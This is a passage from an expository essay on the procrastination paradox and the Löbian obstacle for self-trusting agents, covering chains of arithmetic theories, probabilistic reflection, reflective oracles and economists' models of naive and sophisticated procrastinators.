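The argument uses trust only at step 4, and only for the sentence F(n+1), so it doesn't need full trust. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal reasoning applies to any agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough, however the agent works. The agent doesn't need unlimited time either, because the proof is short enough to find within a generous time limit.

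Agents without this trust do better here, although the same distrust made agents quit a profitable game. If all the agents use PA, the rule has agent m press only if PA fails to prove some sentence, which can happen only if PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a later agent presses. Agent 0 therefore has no proof that it can wait, and it presses at once. Fallenstein and Soares make the same observation about ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox.

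The simplest way to give agents full trust is to have them all use one theory that proves its own soundness. By Löb's theorem, that theory is inconsistent, so it proves every sentence, including a false one about the button. *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes how, in general, the strongest remedies for distrust lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. To see procrastination without inconsistency, we need a series of different theories.

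### A false belief without a contradiction

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each theory in an infinite series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on includes PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects for which all the theory's axioms hold. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains objects that obey the axioms but are larger than every ordinary number. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* calls them infinite natural numbers.

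PA's axioms cannot exclude infinite numbers, and *Integers can be infinite* gives a short proof. It adds a new symbol a to PA, with the axioms "a is not 0", "a is not 1", "a is not 2" and so on forever. Any proof of a contradiction from the enlarged theory would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms, say those up to "a is not 500". But 501 satisfies all of those, so the same proof with 501 in place of a would derive a contradiction from PA alone. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too. Every consistent theory has a model, and in a model of this one a is an infinite number. It has a next number, a+1, and a previous one, a−1, but counting down from it never reaches 0.

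The button argument proves the theorem. Take any series of theories in which each vouches for the next, provided that arithmetic can describe the series, as it can any series a computer program could list. The diagonal lemma gives a formula P(n) that PA proves equivalent to "Tₙ does not prove F(n)", where F(n) is the statement that P(m) holds for some m greater than n. This is the agents' rule written as arithmetic. By the five steps above, Tₙ proves F(n) for every n. So P(n) is false for every ordinary number n, which makes F(n) false too. Each theory therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers are not a model of any of them.

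This does not make the theories inconsistent. For any particular m, PA can check the proof that agent m relies on when it waits, so PA proves that agent m does not press. T₀ therefore proves "agent 1 does not press", "agent 2 does not press" and so on, along with "some agent after agent 0 presses". No finite set of these sentences about particular agents contradicts the claim that some agent presses. In every model of T₀, an agent whose number is infinite presses, but the actual row contains no such agent. The agents' belief that a later agent will press is false, but no amount of waiting will expose the error. Even after a million agents have waited, the next one still has a proof that an agent after it will press.

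Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft on tiling agents contains an example of such a series, known as Marcello's waterfall. Each Tₙ consists of PA and axioms to the effect that if the number n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, no number codes such a proof, and PA can prove this for any given n. Each theory in the series therefore proves, in effect, that whatever the next one proves is true.

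The odd condition about ZFC keeps the waterfall consistent. PA can check each number individually, but it cannot prove that all of them pass, because that would prove ZFC consistent. So PA cannot rule out that the chain of trust stops somewhere, and T₀ proves that it does. If every number passed the check, the five steps would work for every agent and none would press. T₀ proves this and also proves that some agent presses, so it proves that some number fails the check. The first agent therefore puts off pressing the button while believing that ZFC is inconsistent.

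### Ending the chain

A chain of agents therefore cannot be endless and have full trust at every link if its theories are sound. The waterfall has an endless chain and full trust, and its theories are unsound. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* likewise attributes the problem to building a sequence of logical systems that each treat the next as sound.

If the agents' theories are sound, some agent will press the button. An agent waits only if it has a proof that a later agent will press, and in a sound theory that conclusion is true, so the agents cannot all wait. A designer who wants this guarantee has to give up either the endless chain or some of the trust in later agents.

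Suppose the row ends with agent 7, and the agents use the descending theories from PA₇ down to PA. Nobody comes after agent 7, so PA could prove that a later agent presses only if PA were inconsistent. Agent 7 therefore presses. Agent 6 uses PA₁, which proves that PA is consistent, so it can prove that agent 7 will press, and it waits. Agents 0 to 5 wait for similar reasons. The button is pressed, but only at the last possible moment.

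The length of the row need not be fixed in advance. The relation between each agent and its successor only has to be well-founded, meaning that no chain of successors goes on forever. For example, each agent could carry a counter that its successor must lower, and the first agent could choose any starting number. The drawback, as with the descending theories, is that there must be a last handover.

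A finite universe helps only if the agents also take its end into account. Suppose the universe stops after a thousand steps, but the agents reason with the waterfall theories as if the row were endless. Then all thousand agents wait, and no one presses the button before the universe ends.

According to a comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the problem is just a failure of well-founded recursion. An ordinary proof by induction shows that each domino knocks over the next and that the first domino falls. The agents have shown how a press would pass back along the chain from a later agent to an earlier one, but not that any agent presses. On this account, the inference to "the next agent or one after it will press" is invalid, and the problem can arise only if the chain of successors has no end.

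The comment is right about why the conclusion is false. But the agent's proof considers two cases for the next agent and applies the trust axiom once, without induction, and every step is valid in Tₙ. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject the axiom "if Tₙ₊₁ proves F(n+1), then F(n+1)", which every system with unlimited trust in its successors contains. Demanding a base case means giving up the endless chain, or at least the trust that lets an agent rely on a button press that no particular agent has committed to making.

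Another participant in the same discussion finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail in them. The reply, which its writer credits to Soares, is that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, even in an endless row. A formal account that misses this has not captured how people reason. I find the reply persuasive, though it gives no example of a finite case where the same trust leads to a bad act. The stronger reason for concern is that an agent may have no known last step, and in the waterfall the first agent already holds false beliefs.

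### Trusting claims that one case could refute

The remaining option is to keep the chain endless and limit the trust. If each agent has a time limit, a finite computation can settle whether agent m presses. But the claim "some agent presses" could be false without any single case refuting it. By contrast, if "no agent ever destroys the world" is false and the world is computable, a finite computation can confirm the first step at which the world is destroyed. Logicians call this second kind of claim, that every number passes some mechanical check, a Π₁ sentence.

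A Π₁ sentence is a claim that every number passes some computable check. If the claim is false, some number fails the check, and PA can prove that it fails. A theory that includes PA and proves a false Π₁ sentence is therefore inconsistent. So to trust a later self about Π₁ sentences, an agent needs to prove only that the later self's theory is consistent.

*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) gives an infinite sequence of theories with this limited trust. It is a version of the waterfall with a weaker axiom about the next theory. Each Tₙ is PA with the axiom "if n does not code a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The proof that these theories are consistent begins with reasoning in ZFC and ends with reasoning outside it.

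1. Reason in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Let k be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction.
2. PA can check that k codes such a proof, so the extra axiom of Tₖ has no effect, and Tₖ proves the same sentences as PA.
3. The theory before it then amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent". The one before that adds the consistency of this theory, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that every theory built this way is consistent.
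4. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", which is the same as "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
5. Now suppose that T₀ really is inconsistent. ZFC can check the contradiction, and by step 4 it then proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is inconsistent.

So T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are then consistent too. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ could prove that, but it could also prove the opposite from its own axiom, so Tₙ would be inconsistent as well. Repeating this argument for each earlier theory would make T₀ inconsistent.

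All the theories are consistent, so each extra axiom is true and the theories are sound. In the button problem, step 4 of the agents' argument no longer works, because "some later agent presses" is not a Π₁ sentence. An agent that finds no other proof of that sentence presses the button. If an agent finds one and waits, a later agent does press, because the theories are sound.

Each theory in the series is still weaker than the one before, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove this about itself. Fallenstein shows that the loss is mild by one standard measure, which ranks the strength of theories by ordinals. Ordinals extend the counting numbers, and no sequence of them can decrease forever. The theories' ordinals can therefore fall only finitely many times, so from some point on all the agents' theories are equally strong by this measure.

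Limited trust also makes some good plans impossible to justify. Suppose the button is in another building, so the agent cannot press it today and has to send a successor. The agent can trust the successor not to destroy the world on the way, but this trust does not cover a proof that the successor will eventually press. A deadline helps because the trust does cover claims that a finite computation can settle, such as "some agent presses within 100 steps". But the designer must then choose the deadline, and the agent has no reason to prefer a press at step 101 to no press at all.

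### Discounting the future

A discounted goal avoids a sharp deadline by giving later rewards less weight. For example, suppose the agents earn 0.9^t at each step t, starting when one of them presses the button. If agent 0 presses, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it waits, the total is at most 9, however soon a later agent presses. So agent 0 should press, and it can work this out without trusting the later agents.

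Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to extend limited trust to a broad class of goals. Let uₜ be the reward at step t under a proposed plan and vₜ the reward under the default, with every reward between 0 and 1. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, and suppose the weights add up to a finite total. The agent needs to prove that

Σ γₜuₜ ≥ Σ γₜvₜ,

where both sums run over all steps. This looks like a claim about the whole infinite future, but it is equivalent to the following condition for every pair of numbers N and M:

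(γ₀u₀ + … + γ_N u_N) + (all weights after step N) ≥ γ₀v₀ + … + γ_M v_M.

The left side is what the plan has earned by step N plus the most it could still earn. The right side is what the default has earned by step M. If the plan is worse than the default, the left side is smaller than the right for some N and M. When the rewards, the weights and their total are computable fractions, a finite calculation can check each pair, so the comparison is a Π₁ sentence.

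In the example, waiting fails this check. At N = 0 the waiting agent has earned nothing and can still earn at most 9, while an agent that pressed at once has earned about 9.015 after 22 steps. So no consistent theory that includes PA can prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing.

However, the discount changes the goal. The original agents did not care when somebody pressed, but under this discount a press at step 100 is worth less than 0.0003. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one participant asks whether a wonderful human civilization that died after some finite time could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. A discounted goal implies that it could. With weights of 0.9^t, the first 44 steps contain more than 99% of the total possible value. A gentler discount makes that period longer, but some finite period still contains nearly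 all the value. Discounting is reasonable if the agent's actual goal values later outcomes less in this way, but a designer who adds it only to escape the paradox has given the agent a different goal.

### One theory for every agent

The 2013 draft on tiling agents also contains a construction, first called parametric polymorphism and later model polymorphism, in which every agent uses the same theory. The theory has an extra symbol, κ (kappa), for an unspecified natural number. Under its trust axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves A(κ), then A(κ−1) is true. An agent that trusts a copy of itself therefore gets a slightly weaker conclusion than the copy proved.

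This small loss is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. If κ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true, so everything the theory proves is true. If everything the theory proves is true when κ is n, then the axiom is also true when κ is n+1, because it implies only statements about n. By induction, the theory is sound for every value of κ.

The loss does no harm if the goal is "no disaster in the next κ steps". Suppose tomorrow's agent proves that its act meets this goal, counting from tomorrow. Today's agent can conclude that there will be no disaster in the κ−1 steps from tomorrow. If today's step is also safe, that makes κ safe steps from today, which is what today's agent has to prove. It can therefore approve an unchanged later self, and that later self can do the same. With the button, today's agent can conclude only that if κ is above 0, some later agent presses it. Today's agent cannot rule out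 that κ is 0, so it has no proof that it can wait, and it presses the button.

Both polymorphism and Fallenstein's series avoid the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a workshop on the subject, discusses their remaining problems. One is that waterfall agents cannot trust an exact copy of themselves. An agent with a strict safety goal may then prefer to shut itself down, because it can't prove that it will stay safe. It can avoid this by replacing itself with a slightly altered successor, but it would have to do so every time it examined its own code. Polymorphism removes the need for constant rewriting, but Yudkowsky argued that it does so only technically, since the agent trusts its later self merely because that self comes later.

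An agent also has trouble trusting its earlier self. Suppose it proves a difficult theorem P, writes P in a notebook and forgets the proof. When it finds the note a week later, it knows that it writes down only what it has proved, so it can prove □P. But by Löb's theorem it cannot in general move from □P to P, so it has to prove the theorem again. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that an agent should be willing to act on □P, □□P and so on exactly as it acts on P, without inferring P from them. This makes the notebook usable, but it doesn't overcome the original obstacle.

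Weaver's rule also doesn't let an agent learn from a copy of itself. Suppose the agent faces a long calculation and sees a copy, in the same situation, finish the calculation and take act b. Taking b as well would save the agent a lot of work. Under Weaver's rule, the agent can prove that the copy proved the sentence "b is safe" with some number of boxes in front, but it can't tell how many, so it has no particular sentence to act on. Polymorphism doesn't help, because it covers a copy's future decisions, not the decision the agent faces now.

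A commenter on *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* warns against making such copying too easy. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take act b, the agent could conclude that b must be safe and take it, whatever b was. The post's author responded by requiring that the copy had decided on its own, or at least that any chain of copying started with an agent that did.

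## Whether probabilities in place of proofs remove the problem

The agents that ran into the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox acted only on proofs, but in the boxes problem 95% confidence is enough to turn down the $70. Löb's theorem is about provability, so an agent that works with probabilities might escape it. Stuart Armstrong, whom Demski and colleagues credit with the idea, examined in April 2013 what happens to Löb's theorem when "provable" is replaced with "has a probability above some level".

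### Where the proof of Löb's theorem stops

Let Pr(A) be the probability that a system assigns to the sentence A. The system can reason about its own probabilities, so Pr may appear inside its sentences. Löb's theorem has a counterpart in which "has a probability of at least 0.9" replaces "provable": if the system proves "if Pr(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q", then it proves Q.

Löb's proof relied on three provability conditions. Armstrong's versions for probability are, in effect:

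- (a) If the system proves A, it also proves that Pr(A) ≥ r, for any r below 1.
- (b) If "if A, then B" has a probability of at least 1 − s, and A has a probability of at least 1 − t, then B has a probability of at least 1 − s − t. At worst, the chances of error add up.
- (c) If Pr(A) ≥ r, then for any margin m above 0, the system is almost certain that Pr(A) ≥ r − m.

"Almost certain" means assigning a probability as close to 1 as we like. The margin in (c) is new. Under (c), a system that assigns A a probability of exactly 0.95 can be almost certain that this probability is at least 0.949, but not that it is at least 0.95.

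Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q", and assume the system proves "if Pr(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q". The system can reason as follows.

1. Suppose that Pr(L) ≥ 0.951.
2. By (c), it is almost certain that Pr(L) ≥ 0.95.
3. L and "Pr(L) ≥ 0.95" together imply Q. By (b), Pr(Q) is at least 0.951 minus a tiny amount, which is above 0.9.
4. By the assumption, Q is true.
5. So if Pr(L) ≥ 0.951, then Q.

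In Löb's proof, the line corresponding to line 5 was exactly the right-hand side of the equivalence, so L followed. Here L is equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q", which also covers probabilities between 0.95 and 0.951. Line 5 doesn't cover those probabilities, so the proof stops. A smaller margin would make this range smaller, but only a margin of zero would eliminate it.

Armstrong also found a counterexample, so no other proof can work. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so by (a) it proves that "0 = 1 is false" has a probability of at least 0.99. If it can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that Pr(0 = 1) ≤ 0.01. It therefore proves "if Pr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first part is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system would then prove 0 = 1. The same argument works for any level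 above 0. PA can't prove the corresponding sentence about its own proofs.

This removes a barrier, but it doesn't yet give an agent grounds for trust. The counterexample concerns a sentence that the system has already refuted. An agent facing the two boxes shouldn't expect to prove "if tomorrow's self gives box A a probability of 0.95, the money is in box A", because claims with that probability should be false one time in twenty. The agent needs a probability function that can describe itself accurately, and it isn't obvious that one exists.

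### A probability function that describes itself

Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that a language expressive enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) reviews the usual responses, which are to define truth in a second, richer language or to leave some sentences neither true nor false. The second option also leaves many harmless sentences about the system itself undefined. In the draft, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász propose giving the language its own probability function instead.

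*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains why no coherent function Pr can satisfy the requirement that Pr(A) lies between a and b exactly when the system is certain that it does. The counterexample is a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has probability below 1". If its probability is below 1, the system is certain of that, and therefore certain of the sentence, so its probability is 1. If its probability is 1, the system is certain of the sentence, and therefore certain that its probability is below 1, so its probability must be below 1.

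Christiano and colleagues therefore keep only one direction, with strict bounds. Their reflection principle covers every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

Dropping the other direction loses little, because the principle implies a slightly looser version of it. If the system gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Pr(A) ≤ b", then Pr(A) lies between a and b, inclusive.

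To see what the strict bounds do, let G be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1/2", that is, "my probability is below one half".

- If Pr(G) were below 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G. Then Pr(G) would be 1.
- If Pr(G) were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. Then Pr(G) would be 0.
- If Pr(G) is exactly 1/2, the system is certain that Pr(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. Each of these intervals extends to both sides of 1/2, so the system can remain unsure whether Pr(G) is a tiny bit below 1/2. It gives that possibility a probability of 1/2, as it should, since that possibility is G.

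If the principle used ≤ instead of <, we could set both a and b to 1/2. The system would then be certain that Pr(G) is exactly 1/2, and so certain that G is false, which would make Pr(G) zero.

The system assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) being within 1/n of 1/2, for every ordinary number n, yet it assigns probability 1/2 to Pr(G) being below 1/2. Nonstandard models explain how both can hold. A probability function is coherent if we can assign weights to models so that Pr(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true. In half of the models by weight, Pr(G) is below 1/2 by an infinitesimal amount, less than 1/n for every ordinary number n. Dividing 1 by an infinitesimal gives an infinite number, so these models are nonstandard, like those in the theorem about chains of proof-based agents that Yudkowsky presents. The system therefore avoids the liar paradox by putting half of its weight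 on nonstandard models.

Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable function exists. Their proof assigns each candidate function a collection of coherent functions, those that are certain of every statement of the form "a < Pr(A) < b" that is true of the candidate. The theorem guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own collection and so satisfies the reflection principle. Strict bounds matter here too, because a value strictly inside an interval stays inside if it changes slightly, and the theorem needs this kind of continuity.

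The proof gives no method for computing the function. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* says the result doesn't resolve the Löbian obstacle, because resolving it would require a computable version and a worked-out account of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

The principle also leaves some probabilities open. It is consistent with assigning the sentence "my probability is above one half" a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1. The corresponding sentence for proofs is Henkin's sentence, which Löb's theorem shows is provable. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) grew out of an attempt to settle sentences about their own probability with a probabilistic version of the theorem. The same freedom arises when agents decide about the button.

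### What the system cannot believe about itself

A system can satisfy the reflection principle, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that such a system must give probability zero to the statement that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle.

Suppose the system gave this statement a probability of 1%. Let G now be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.995".

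1. The reflection principle forces Pr(G) to be exactly 0.995, by the same reasoning as for one half.
2. That reasoning also works inside the system. In every model in which the statement is true, Pr(G) is exactly 0.995, so G is false.
3. Those models have a total weight of 1%, so Pr(G) can be at most 0.99. This contradicts step 1.

For any smaller probability, a threshold closer to 1 gives the same contradiction. This result ended a plan to start the system with a little confidence in its own principle and raise that confidence by conditioning on the principle repeatedly.

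I think this is a serious limitation for an agent that has to trust its later selves. Under the Vingean principle, the agent must reason in general terms about conclusions it has not yet drawn. But if its later self uses the same probabilities, the agent has to reject a true general statement about them. It can be right about its own probability for each sentence and still be unable to believe that it is right about all of them.

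### The button returns

Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano and colleagues' system faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. The reflection principle alone produces it. As before, let F(n) be "some agent later than n presses the button". Agent n waits if Pr(F(n)) = 1 and presses the button otherwise.

1. Suppose that Pr(F(n)) is below 1 for some n.
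2. F(n+1) implies F(n), so Pr(F(n+1)) is also below 1.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that Pr(F(n+1)) is below 1, and so it is certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. Then the system is certain of F(n), so Pr(F(n)) = 1, which contradicts step 1.

Every agent is therefore certain that a later one will press, and none of them does. Requiring less than certainty doesn't help. If agents wait whenever the probability of a later press is at least 0.99, the same reasoning shows that this probability is always at least 0.99, so again they all wait.

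This argument assumes that the agents can look up the exact value of Pr(F(n)), which no ordinary program can do. The outcome is slightly different in a related construction that specifies exactly what the agents can look up.

### Agents that consult a reflective oracle

An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that a program can question while it runs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define one that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A question consists of a program M, which may flip coins and is certain to stop with output 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The oracle is reflective if its answers always follow these rules:

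- If M outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be yes or no, at random and with any odds.

Letting the oracle give either answer in the last case serves the same purpose as the strict bounds in the reflection principle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that follows the rules for all such programs at once.

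An agent that has to choose between act 0 and act 1 needs only one question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of the two acts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this is above 1/2, which it is exactly when act 1 is better. For example, if act 0 pays $20 (utility 1) and act 1 pays $15 (utility 0.75), the program outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The answer is no, and the agent takes the $20. If the acts are equally good, the oracle may pick either.

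The agent's environment can contain other agents of the same kind, including its later selves, so the agent can predict them without proving that their reasoning is sound. When a finite number of these agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, for instance, each player calls heads half the time.

For the button problem, let Bₙ be a program meant to output 1 if agent n or any later agent presses. Bₙ can't run all the later agents, because there is no last one. Instead it outputs 1 if agent n presses or if Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1, and it uses the oracle to draw an output for Bₙ₊₁ with the right probability. Let bₙ be the probability that Bₙ outputs 1.

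Agent n asks the oracle whether bₙ₊₁ is above 1, waits if the answer is yes and presses if it is no. If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, the oracle must answer no, so the agent presses. If bₙ₊₁ is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer, so the question is useful even though no probability is above 1.

1. Suppose that bₙ is below 1 for some n.
2. Bₙ outputs 1 whenever Bₙ₊₁ does, so bₙ₊₁ is also below 1.
3. Agent n therefore has to press.
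4. Then Bₙ is certain to output 1, so bₙ = 1, which contradicts step 1.

So bₙ is 1 for every n. This leaves the oracle free to answer every agent either way, and all of the following outcomes are consistent with its rules:

| Chance that agent n presses, for every n | Chance that anyone ever presses | bₙ, for every n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/(n+2)² | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

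In the third case, agent 0 presses with probability 1/4, agent 1 with probability 1/9, agent 2 with probability 1/16 and so on. The chance that they all wait is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2. In the last case nobody presses, although every agent estimates the probability of a later press as 1. With the oracle in place of the reflection principle, the agents are no longer bound to procrastinate, but a designer still can't rely on them to press.

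The result about Nash equilibria does not prevent this, because it covers only finitely many players with payoffs that a halting program can compute. Any agent in a row that waits forever could do better by pressing, but no program can check every agent in an endless row and then report that nobody pressed. Bₙ instead uses a rule that links each agent to the next, and the rule is satisfied if every program in the row outputs 1, whether or not anyone presses.

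### Which features matter, and what might be changed

As with proof-based agents, the paradox arises only if the chain of agents is endless and the goal has no deadline. Otherwise, some agent is the last one able to press the button in time, and it can't leave the task to a later agent.

It also depends on a tie between pressing now and waiting. Pressing now is certain to achieve the goal, so an agent that maximizes its chance of success can wait only if it assigns probability 1 to a later press. If there were a 1% chance at each handover that the next agent never got its turn, waiting would have at most a 0.99 probability of success, and every agent would press. Trust just below 1 can therefore lead to a different choice than complete trust, at least for agents that aren't satisfied with 0.99.

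Fallenstein's suggested repair addresses the missing deadline. He proposes restricting agents to continuous utility functions, for which sufficiently late acts can make only a small difference, and then trying to prove that agents with reflective oracles choose well. Discounting is one way to meet this restriction. Suppose that everyone waits, and let vₙ be the value that agent n expects from this. Without discounting, vₙ only has to equal vₙ₊₁, so all the agents can expect a value of 1. If each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, vₙ = 0.9 × vₙ₊₁. Applying this 50 times shows that vₙ is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and applying it further pushes this limit towards zero, so the agents' false hopes can no longer support one another. As with agents that use proofs, the restriction rules out goals that really have no deadline, because they aren't continuous.

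Another possible repair is to weaken what the system believes about its own probabilities. In the comments on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a participant suggests trying to break the probabilistic button argument by building a fixed error into the inner version of the reflection principle. The system might then be unable to prove that the probability of an eventual press is above a certain level. Another commenter replies that one version of this already follows from the existing principle for each sentence separately, but that it is hard to make the system certain of a single statement that covers all sentences. This commenter recalls a proof by Christiano that doing so is impossible when the error is small. A later commenter sketches a possible proof, but warns that it needs checking and may rule out only a slightly stronger principle.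 Nobody in the discussion has a good rule for letting the error vary from sentence to sentence, so this repair remains open.

Even a repaired oracle would be hard to build. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable: a program can approximate them by revising its answers until they stop changing, though it may never be able to detect when they have. The paper also says that the assumption that all players share the same oracle is hard to justify. Sharing seems more natural when the players are one agent at different times. But an agent still revising its approximation, like the logical inductors that came later, will have different answers tomorrow from the ones it uses today to predict what it will do.

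## Misjudging one's later choices where no proof is involved

An agent can misjudge its later self without proving anything or considering self-referential sentences. Economists have studied the simplest case, in which someone plans to do a job next week and, when next week comes, plans to do it the week after. Philosophers have asked how far people should trust the opinions they expect to hold later. Neither debate depends on Löb's theorem, and both include agents that trust themselves too much and agents that trust themselves too little.

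### Four Saturdays and one report

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday and has four weeks to write a report for work. Writing it means missing one Saturday's film. The films get better each week, and their values to this person are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they write it.

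The person is also biased toward the present. At each moment, they count immediate costs and benefits in full and multiply all later ones by β, here one half. Someone without this bias (β = 1) would write the report in week 1, at a cost of 3.

Suppose the person doesn't know about the bias and expects to carry out whichever plan looks best today.

1. In week 1, writing the report costs 3. Writing it in week 2 would cost 5, which counts as 2.5 today. They wait, and plan to write it next week.
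2. In week 2, the cost of 5 has become immediate and counts in full. Next week's cost of 8 counts as only 4, so they wait again.
3. In week 3, they compare 8 now with 13/2 = 6.5 and wait once more.
4. In week 4, they have to write the report and miss the best film, at a cost of 13.

A person who knows about the bias can work backwards from the deadline. In week 3 they would wait, because 6.5 is less than 8. So in week 2 the alternative to writing the report is writing it in week 4, which counts as 6.5. That is more than 5, so they would write it in week 2. In week 1 they can therefore expect to write it in week 2, which counts as 2.5. That is less than 3, so they wait and write the report in week 2.

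The agents that never press the button also leave a task to a later self that does the same, but their preferences stay the same at every step, and only their belief about later agents is wrong. If they knew that no later agent would press, they would press at once. In the cinema example, the person's preferences change. In week 1 they would rather write the report in week 2 than in week 3 (2.5 against 4), but in week 2 they would rather leave it until week 3 (4 against 5). Predicting their own choices correctly saves them 8 of the 10 points they would otherwise lose to the bias, but they still write the report a week later than someone without the bias.

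O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when costs are immediate, even a tiny bias can severely harm people who don't foresee it, but does little harm to people who do. For example, suppose β is 0.9 and the cost of a task rises by 10% a week. Waiting one week always seems slightly better than acting now, since 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so a person who doesn't foresee the next delay waits until the deadline. If that is 20 weeks away, the cost grows nearly sevenfold. Waiting two weeks seems worse than acting now, since 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.089, so a person who foresees later delays puts the task off for one week at most.

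### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

O'Donoghue and Rabin call a chooser naive if it doesn't foresee the bias and so expects its later selves to have today's preferences. A sophisticated chooser knows what its later selves will prefer, predicts what they will do, and picks the best act given that prediction. O'Donoghue and Rabin trace both assumptions to the economists Robert Strotz (1956) and Robert Pollak (1968).

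Sophistication helps in the report example, but it leads to a worse outcome in a second example. Someone has a coupon for one film and no money for another. The same four films are showing in successive weeks, and seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. With β at one half, the naive chooser passes up the films worth 3 and 5 because they expect to see the best film, which counts as 6.5. In week 3 they give in and see the film worth 8. The sophisticated chooser correctly expects to give in that week, which makes waiting less attractive in the earlier weeks. In week 2, waiting would get them the third film, which counts as 4, so they would see the second film, worth 5. In week 1 they therefore compare 3 now with 5/2 = 2.5 and use the coupon on the worst film.

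Sophisticated choosers can also act too early when the cost is immediate. Suppose a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 if written on Saturday or Sunday. The sport the student would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. A student without the bias would do best to write on Saturday, for a net gain of 10. But on Saturday the biased student would prefer to wait, because writing on Sunday is then valued at (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5 and writing immediately at 18/2 − 8 = 1. The sophisticated student knows this on Friday and writes the paper then to avoid writing it on Sunday.

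Philosophers of decision add a third kind of agent, the resolute chooser. It adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries out that plan because it adopted it, even when its later self would prefer to deviate. O'Donoghue and Rabin's model doesn't include a resolute chooser, but the definition determines what one would do with their numbers.

| Example | No bias | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
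|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report (costs 3, 5, 8, 13) | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 2 | Week 2 |
| Coupon (rewards 3, 5, 8, 13) | Week 4 | Week 3 | Week 1 | Week 4 |
| Paper (Friday to Sunday) | Saturday | Sunday | Friday | Saturday |

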